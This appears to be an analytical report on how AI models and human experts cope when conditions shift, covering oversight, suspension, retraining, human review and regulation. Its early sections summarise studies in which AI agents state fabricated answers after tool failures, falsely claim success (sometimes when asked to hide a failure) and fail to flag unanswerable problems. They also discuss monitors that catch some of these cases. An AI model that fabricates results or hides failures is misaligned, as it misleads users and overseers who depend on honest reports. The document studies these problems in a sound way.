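Training a model to reason at length can make it less likely to decline to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on unanswerable questions, including some based on outdated information, and found that such training worsened abstention by 24% on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models often register internally that a problem has no solution but do not indicate this in their answers. If the same is true when conditions change, some models may detect a problem without warning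 the user.

Models' calibration can also get worse when the subject matter is unfamiliar. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that it held up well on questions translated into Marathi, an Indian language, but was much worse on questions about local knowledge. The two sets of questions differed in other ways, so local content may not be the only cause. The models also stayed highly confident in answers they had made up.

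### Whether agents report a problem

Agents can miss a change even when researchers ask them about it directly. In the hidden-rule test *AdaExploreBench*, Wang and colleagues asked agents to describe the rule before and after it changed. The two descriptions were identical in 36% of the episodes that the researchers could compare, and in 66% of GPT-6 Luna's. Agents were better at noticing that a new factor mattered than at noticing that a familiar one now had the opposite effect.

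An agent may also see relevant information and ignore it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in the computer environments where agents worked. In over 90% of attempts at one set of tasks, agents saw documentation of a command that would return the solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7% of attempts. This suggests that agents rarely revise a plan after an unexpected discovery, although some may have avoided the command because using it looked like cheating.

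Whether an agent reports a failed tool depends on how obvious the failure is. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, made tools fail in 2,100 runs with four models. When a tool refused access, agents reported that they could not finish in 78% of runs and stated a wrong answer as fact in 15%. When a tool returned only part of the data with no error message, they stated a wrong answer as fact in 38%. One agent added up half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750.

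Reminders and clearer reporting formats help models report failures honestly. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), adding one sentence that named a failure state cut dishonest reports by about a factor of ten. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, gave six models visible tool failures, and 23% of the models' responses falsely claimed success. In the three models tested first, almost all such claims came when the user forced a choice or asked the model to hide the failure. Requiring separate entries for status, evidence, limitations and next action cut the overall rate of false claims to under 1%. But a model can fill in such a report correctly only if it has detected the failure.

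A separate monitor can catch some failures that an agent misses. Kaynar and colleagues had a stronger model watch each agent and a program check the final answer against what the tools had returned. Fabricated answers fell from 17% to 11% of runs. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that simple statistical detectors caught four to eight times as many false claims of success as the best AI judge, with the same amount of human checking. These detectors learned from examples of the same kind of task, so they could become unreliable when the tasks change.

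### When to trust an expert's confidence

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had studied the errors of expert intuition, while his colleague in the field Gary Klein had studied its successes among firefighters and nurses. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough for cues to predict outcomes and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is not a reliable sign that these conditions hold.

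Weather forecasting meets both conditions fairly well. Forecasters see similar patterns many times and soon learn whether it rained. In 1977 Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler reported that American forecasters' stated chances of rain closely matched how often it rained.

Political experts are often overconfident in their forecasts. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected about 82,000 probability estimates from 284 experts over roughly two decades. Events that the experts considered impossible happened about 15% of the time, and about 25% of those they considered certain did not happen. Simple statistical rules did better than the experts. Experts who drew on many ideas were better calibrated than those who relied on one big theory. The forecasts cover the end of the Soviet Union, but these overall figures do not show whether calibration was worse around sudden political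 changes than in calmer years.

After a regime shift, familiar cues no longer predict the same outcomes, so the first of Kahneman and Klein's conditions is not met. An expert may not notice the change. A doctor who has seen hundreds of cases of bacterial pneumonia may recognize the usual signs just as quickly in a patient with a new virus. Practice and feedback can rebuild good intuition only after the new conditions become regular enough to learn.

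Experts may also sense that conditions are unusual and still not allow for enough uncertainty. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey examined more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns by financial executives, collected over ten years. The executives' 80% intervals contained the actual return only 36% of the time. When markets were more uncertain, the executives lowered the bottom of their intervals, but their calibration was still worst in those periods.

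### Comparing both sides on the same shift

Tetlock's experts were wrong about 25% of the predictions they called certain, and Nel's models were wrong in 15% to 32% of the answers they gave with over 90% confidence. These similar rates are weak evidence that experts and models are equally overconfident, because the questions came from different decades and differed in difficulty.

No study seems to measure all three abilities in both people and models during the same shift. The study of German and Polish COVID-19 forecasts comes closest, because it includes how confident the crowd and the models were about the same outcomes. The crowd adapted faster than the models but was more overconfident. However, neither had to identify when conditions had changed.

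The urn experiments could fill part of this gap, because participants stated the probability of a switch after every ball. Researchers could give language models the same sequences and compare how soon models and people detect a switch and how often they raise false alarms. Testing whether they warn anyone would require a more realistic task, in which nobody asks about a change and reporting one has a drawback, such as having to stop work.

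Such a study would also have to compare models and doctors under similar monitoring. It could fairly compare an unmonitored model with a doctor working alone, but a monitored model is closer to a doctor whose hospital tracks patients' outcomes.

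## What the evidence implies for oversight

To limit the harm from a failing model, a hospital can monitor it more closely, switch it off, have people review its output, combine its forecasts with human ones, run several different models, or retrain it. Most of these measures work better if someone notices the failure quickly, but detection can take months.

### How long a failure can stay hidden

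A hospital can check a model's inputs and count its alerts every day, but it can check accuracy only after it knows what happened to the patients. The Veterans score, for example, predicts death or hospitalization within 90 days. If such a model had started to fail when lockdowns began in mid-March 2020, the hospital would not have had complete outcomes for the first affected patients until mid-June.

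Suppose a health system uses a model to score 1,000 patients a week. Of each week's patients, 40 will die or go to the hospital within 90 days, and the model normally flags 20 of those 40. On March 1 conditions change, and it starts flagging only 12.

| Patients checked | Outcomes complete | Correct flags, actual and normal | Patients scored since March 1 | Extra cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
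| First week | June 5 | 12, 20 | About 14,000 | About 110 |
| First four weeks | June 26 | 48, 80 | About 17,000 | About 135 |

A week as bad as the first would occur by chance about once every two years, so staff might reasonably wait for more data. Once four weeks of results are in, the failure is beyond doubt, but by then the model has been failing for almost four months.

The health system could get an earlier answer by counting only deaths and hospital stays in the first two weeks after each score and comparing them with two-week outcomes for earlier patients. But the earliest outcomes come from the sickest patients, whom the model may still identify correctly.

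The choice of measure also matters. In the study by Kolla and colleagues, the Veterans score classified 89.87% of patients correctly in both the first year and the last, even though fewer of its flags were correct by the end. A hospital that tracked only overall accuracy would have seen no change. Kolla and colleagues recommend choosing the measure based on how the model is used. If doctors use it to decide who needs a conversation about end-of-life care, the hospital should track how many of those patients the model misses.

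### When to switch a system off

Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis model because nurses complained, and the CDC withdrew its case forecasts after repeated failures. An organization could instead decide in advance who may suspend a system, what signal would justify suspending it, and what would replace it.

The signal for suspending a model should depend on how good its replacement is, because a model that has become much worse may still be better than the alternative. In the first month of the French lockdown, EDF's standard type of electricity model had more than three times its usual error, but it still beat a method that used only past demand. At the buildings in Melbourne, the frozen neural network's error also more than tripled, and it did worse than simply repeating the last hour's value. A rule that suspends any model whose error triples would have switched off both, even though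 the French model was still better than its replacement.

This comparison is easy for electricity because the replacement can make forecasts continuously with almost no extra work. It is harder when the replacement is a doctor's or nurse's unaided judgment, which hospitals rarely record. Hospitals would need to collect these judgments in normal times, at least for a sample of patients.

Deciding who may suspend a system is also difficult. Nurses see the false alarms first but may not see the cases the model catches. The managers who bought the system may be reluctant to admit it has failed. One compromise would let the nurse in charge silence alerts for a shift and require a committee to make a longer-term decision within a few days. The model could keep making predictions in the background so that the committee could tell when it was safe to turn the alerts back on.

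Rules set in advance are limited because the people who write them have to guess what the next shock will look like. A rule based on the number of alerts would have caught the change at Michigan but not the one at the University of Pennsylvania's cancer center, where the model flagged too few patients. A rule that suspends a model after any unusual change could switch off a good model just when more patients really are in danger.

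### The case for leaving a system running

Suspending a model can also mean losing a useful tool because of a fault that is easy to correct. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (Levy, Coppa and colleagues, 2022) followed models that predict whether a hospitalized COVID-19 patient will be alive after 28 days. At Northwell Health hospitals in New York, survival was 77% among the patients used to build and first test the models and 89% among later ones. The main model's average gap between predicted and actual survival grew from 4.7 to 11.9 percentage points, but its AUROC only fell from 0.772 to 0.758, so it ranked patients almost as well as before.

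Adding the same constant to every patient's log-odds of survival fixed most of the problem. The rise in average survival from 77% to 89% corresponds to adding about 0.9, which changes a 50% prediction to about 71%. With repeated corrections of this kind, the average gap for later patients was 2.1 points. A hospital that had switched the model off for predicting too many deaths would have lost a good ranking of its patients.

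Some systems also do work that people could not take over. The Veterans score covers more than 5 million people every week, and a card company has to approve or decline a payment within seconds. Without a fraud model, the company could accept every payment, block whole categories or use simple rules, but its staff could not examine each payment.

Even where people could take over from an AI system, there may no longer be enough of them. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening with about 106,000 participants. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and their reading workload fell by 44%. If a screening program cut its staff to match, the remaining radiologists would have to do about 79% more reading to return to double reading. In a pandemic, some of them might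 also be ill or needed elsewhere.

However, the trial shows the benefit of AI when it works well, and a sudden change could reduce or reverse that benefit. Leaving a system on can also cause harm beyond its own errors, because it influences the people who use it.

### What wrong predictions do to nurses

Human reviewers may fail to catch a model's mistakes when those mistakes are most serious. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods describe an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. They worked without AI, with an AI-predicted chance of an emergency, with AI notes that highlighted relevant data, or with both.

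The researchers measured how well participants distinguished emergencies from other cases. Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Suppose that without AI a nurse's average concern is 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a difference of 3 points. A 60% improvement raises the difference to 4.8. A 100% loss removes it, and a 120% loss reverses it, so the nurse is more worried about the patients who are not in danger.

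The AI's notes did not stop people from following a wrong prediction, even when the highlighted data contradicted it. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away". The algorithm had trouble with some cases that nurses found easy without it, and nurses who saw its misleading predictions got those cases wrong too.

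A tool that helps in normal times could therefore do harm after a shift. Suppose that a good prediction improves a nurse's performance by 60% and a misleading one worsens it by 108%, the midpoint of the range. If 10% of predictions are misleading, the tool improves performance by about 43% on average. If a new disease raises that share to 40%, performance falls to about 7% below the nurse's performance without AI. The tool stops helping on average when about 36% of its predictions are misleading. Real predictions vary in how misleading they are, so the actual figure would differ.

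Most participants were students reviewing old cases, whereas experienced nurses at a bedside could examine the patient or ask a colleague. The experiment also didn't simulate a regime shift, in which staff might learn to distrust the tool after a few errors. But training may not be enough to prevent the problem. Sánchez cites a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled doctors who had been taught about the limits of AI.

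Human reviewers can also discard good advice. In another trial that Sánchez describes, doctors scored 76% on diagnostic cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, so a reviewer who overrules them too often could do more harm than one who rarely intervenes. Sánchez suggests that doctors form their own view before seeing the AI's answer and then investigate any disagreement. This seems sensible and would leave a record of unaided human judgment, but Sánchez presents it as an untested idea.

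### Whether people lose the skill to take over

Human review and manual replacement both depend on people who can still do the job without AI. The most worrying evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on the screen. Sánchez reports a Polish study in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unaided examinations before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterward. The study only compared results before and after, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the drop.

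A larger Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
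|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from the first period to the last in either group. The less experienced doctors benefited from AI while they had it but did not clearly keep the improvement.

The trial does not rule out a fairly large loss of skill. For the more experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the odds of finding a polyp, relative to the first period, ran from 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end, their detection rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the drop in the Polish study. These doctors had each performed only about 180 examinations with AI, and years of use could have a stronger effect.

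Learning with AI from the start may be different from relying on it later. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later independent work than doctors who had trained without it, but the study included only six doctors. Hospitals could protect against skill loss by having staff do some of their work without AI. Patients treated without AI would lose some of its benefit, but hospitals would have up-to-date results from unaided staff for comparison.

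### Combining human and model forecasts

People and models sometimes make different mistakes, so a combination of their forecasts may hold up better than either. In *Chimeric forecasting*, McAndrew, Codi and colleagues (2022) tested this on weekly US COVID-19 cases and deaths, forecast two or three weeks ahead in six surveys from January to June 2021. They combined forecasts from 46 computational models with those from members of two public forecasting sites, 68 from Metaculus and 323 from Good Judgment Open, and called the result a "chimeric" ensemble.

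Adding people's forecasts to the models' improved the forecasts of cases but not those of deaths. The best version improved the average weighted interval score for cases by about 8,600, but it was one of many that filled in missing forecasts in different ways. The simplest version, which gave equal weight to everyone who had answered every survey, improved the score by only about 2,800. McAndrew and colleagues say in one passage that this version was similar to the models alone, but in another they count it among their best evidence for adding people. Six forecasts of each kind are too few to tell which description is right.

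In all six surveys, the median human and model forecasts of cases were either both too high or both too low. Averaging two forecasts reduces error most when they err in opposite directions. If human forecasts are 10% too high and model forecasts are 20% too high, an average that weights them equally is 15% too high, which is better than the models but worse than the people.

McAndrew and colleagues propose relying on people at the start of an outbreak, while researchers collect data and build models, then adding the models as they become available. Stock analysts' early lead over models in economic crises supports giving people more weight at first and less later. But people may not respond quickly enough. In the McAndrew study, most people submitted their forecasts shortly before each survey closed, after about ten days, and 71% of the human forecasts were missing by the models' deadline,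 compared with 34% of the models' forecasts. Cases and deaths were also mostly falling during the study, so it did not test forecasts at the start of a shock.

A simple calculation shows how much there is to gain from changing the weights. If human and model errors are independent and average zero, with typical sizes H and M, the best weight for the human forecast is

w = M² / (H² + M²)

Suppose people's typical error is 15 in normal times and 25 at the start of a shock, while the model's is 10 and then 40. The best weight to give people's estimates when averaging them with the model's then rises from 31% to 72%.

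| Human weight | Typical error in normal times | Typical error at the start of a shock |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 8.3 | 28.7 |
| 50% | 9.0 | 23.6 |
| 72% | 11.1 | 21.2 |

Changing the weights at exactly the right time would give errors of 8.3 in normal conditions and 21.2 in a shock. A fixed 50% weight does almost as well, with errors of 9.0 and 23.6, and doesn't require anyone to recognize the shock. Shifting weight toward people on a false alarm raises the normal error by about a third. In this example, an organization that can't detect shocks reliably would do better to give people a substantial weight all the time. This result depends on the invented numbers and on the assumption that errors are independent, which the six surveys give some reason to doubt.

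What people know also matters. Following the news seems to have helped economists during China's lockdowns, but it did not keep policymakers from misreading the inflation of 2021. Whether people have relevant information that the model lacks may be a better guide to when human judgment will help than whether a crisis has started. People will have such information less often when the model is a language model that searches the news.

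### Using several different models

An organization can also combine several models, but many models make the same mistakes. Levy and colleagues compared two kinds of regression and a set of boosted trees. Without updates, the average gaps between predicted and actual survival among later patients were 11.9, 11.6 and 10.9 points. The models calculated their predictions in different ways, but all three were trained on data from the same patients, who had a higher death rate than later ones.

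Variety is therefore more useful when it comes from different data or assumptions. The French researchers' Saturday rule, for example, improved a combination of models even though it forecast badly on its own. A hospital could keep a model trained on another region's patients, or a short checklist that uses only vital signs, so it does not depend on how often doctors order tests.

Differences between such models' predictions can also give staff an early warning, before any outcomes are known. The main objection is that staff have to test and maintain every model, and when two models give different predictions for a patient, someone still has to decide which to use. A backup that is less accurate in normal times will also cause some errors if staff use it every day, so it may be more useful for comparison until there is a reason to switch.

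### Retraining without learning the wrong lesson

Retraining an outdated model quickly can fit it to a pattern that is about to disappear. In Munich, models retrained on patients from the first wave did worse in the following months than the old models.

The slower an organization is to respond, the longer a change must last for retraining to be worthwhile. Suppose the old model's error is 4 in normal conditions and 9 in unusual ones, and the retrained model's errors are the reverse. If the organization takes D weeks to notice the change and retrain, and R weeks to notice the return to normal and switch back, retraining reduces total error only if the unusual period lasts longer than D + R weeks. That minimum is two weeks for a retailer that takes one week each time. For a hospital that waits for 90-day outcomes both times, it is about six months, longer than the first wave of COVID-19 in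 Munich.

Kolla and colleagues recommend recalibration for small, frequent shifts and retraining for large, lasting ones, such as the growth of telehealth. Recalibration adjusts a model's probabilities without changing what it has learned about individual features, so it needs less data and is easier to reverse. Recalibration would not help every system, however; the Veterans score, for example, would still flag the same people if recalibration kept patients in the same order.

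Levy and colleagues' results support starting with a small correction. They updated each model whenever its average gap over the latest 2,000 patients exceeded 3 points. For the boosted trees, either adding a single constant or re-estimating the whole model cut the average gap to about 1.5 points. But re-estimation lowered AUROC from 0.762 to 0.749, while adding the constant lowered it only to 0.759. The re-estimated model, fitted to a small group of recent patients, probably lost some of what the original had learned from a larger group.

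An automatic trigger has limits too. Patients' outcomes take 28 days to complete, and a window of 2,000 patients takes roughly six weeks to fill at the study's average rate of about 1,400 a month. A sudden change could be over before it affected the average much. The researchers also chose the window and threshold by comparing several options, and the best choice for COVID-19 may not be best for the next disease.

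A model that helps prevent deaths can also distort the data used to train its replacement. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would die without extra care, and the care saves 20. The records will show a death rate of 20% instead of 40%. A model retrained on those records will give similar patients lower risk scores, and some may miss care that would have saved them. Staff can reduce this problem by recording who received extra care, but in a crisis they may be too busy to do it.

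A cautious policy would keep the old model in use and run the new one alongside it without letting it affect decisions. Staff would switch only after the new model had done better on fresh cases for a set period. The drawback is that patients would still depend on the old model until then, so a small correction to it could be useful.

### European Union rules

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers several of these measures for uses it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can monitor them, override their output and stop them safely. Under the article, overseers should also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Morey, Rayo and Woods object that the article calls for oversight without examining how AI changes people's decisions, and their experiment suggests that being aware of over-reliance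 may do little to prevent it.

Article 72, the European Union's *Post-market monitoring by providers* (2024), requires companies to collect and analyze data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. Under Article 26, an organization that uses a system must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. A hospital with a model that predicts death within 180 days would need to keep them longer to check the predictions, because a patient's outcome may not be known until the log is about six months old.

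These duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses listed in the Act, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. They were postponed partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had appeared.

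The list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage and credit scoring but expressly excludes fraud detection, so the duties will not cover every kind of system that had trouble in 2020. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, systems already on the market when the rules take effect also get a grace period, and the Omnibus clarifies its scope. These systems generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, although those used by public authorities have a separate deadline. This could give some companies a reason to delay redesigning an outdated model.

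### American medical devices and banking

In the United States, the FDA has made it easier to update medical AI. Since December 2022, the law has allowed a manufacturer to ask the agency to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan describes which changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will retrain and test the model, and what risks the changes could create. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again. The FDA's guidance on these plans, finalized in December 2024, covers both automatic and manual updates.

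Such a plan could include recalibration when a disease becomes more or less common. It is less useful for an unexpected shock, because the manufacturer must describe the updates in advance. An update outside the plan may need a new review, which takes time but also gives someone a chance to check whether the change in the data is temporary.

The FDA's approach to monitoring is less developed. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices, but a gradual loss of accuracy may go unreported because nobody may connect a missed diagnosis with a device's failure to issue an alert. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency encouraged manufacturers to plan how they would monitor performance. That September, it asked for public comments on how to measure medical AI's performance in real use and detect declines. Kolla and colleagues want regular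 audits of clinical algorithms, modeled on the safety monitoring of drugs after approval, with regulators setting limits on drift.

Bank regulators have dealt with unreliable models for longer. In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate the capital they must hold. It expects these banks to have procedures for models that perform badly, including restricting their use and adjusting their results. Banks can therefore apply the kind of judgment that economists used in 2020, but people independent of the model's developers should review the adjustments.

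In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. It advised banks to compare forecasts with outcomes and to track "overrides", cases where staff ignored or changed a model's result. It treated overrides that were frequent or consistently improved the results as a sign that the model might need revision. A bank that records overrides alongside the original forecasts and the outcomes can measure whether its staff's corrections helped during a shock, which most of the hospitals and companies studied in 2020 could not do.
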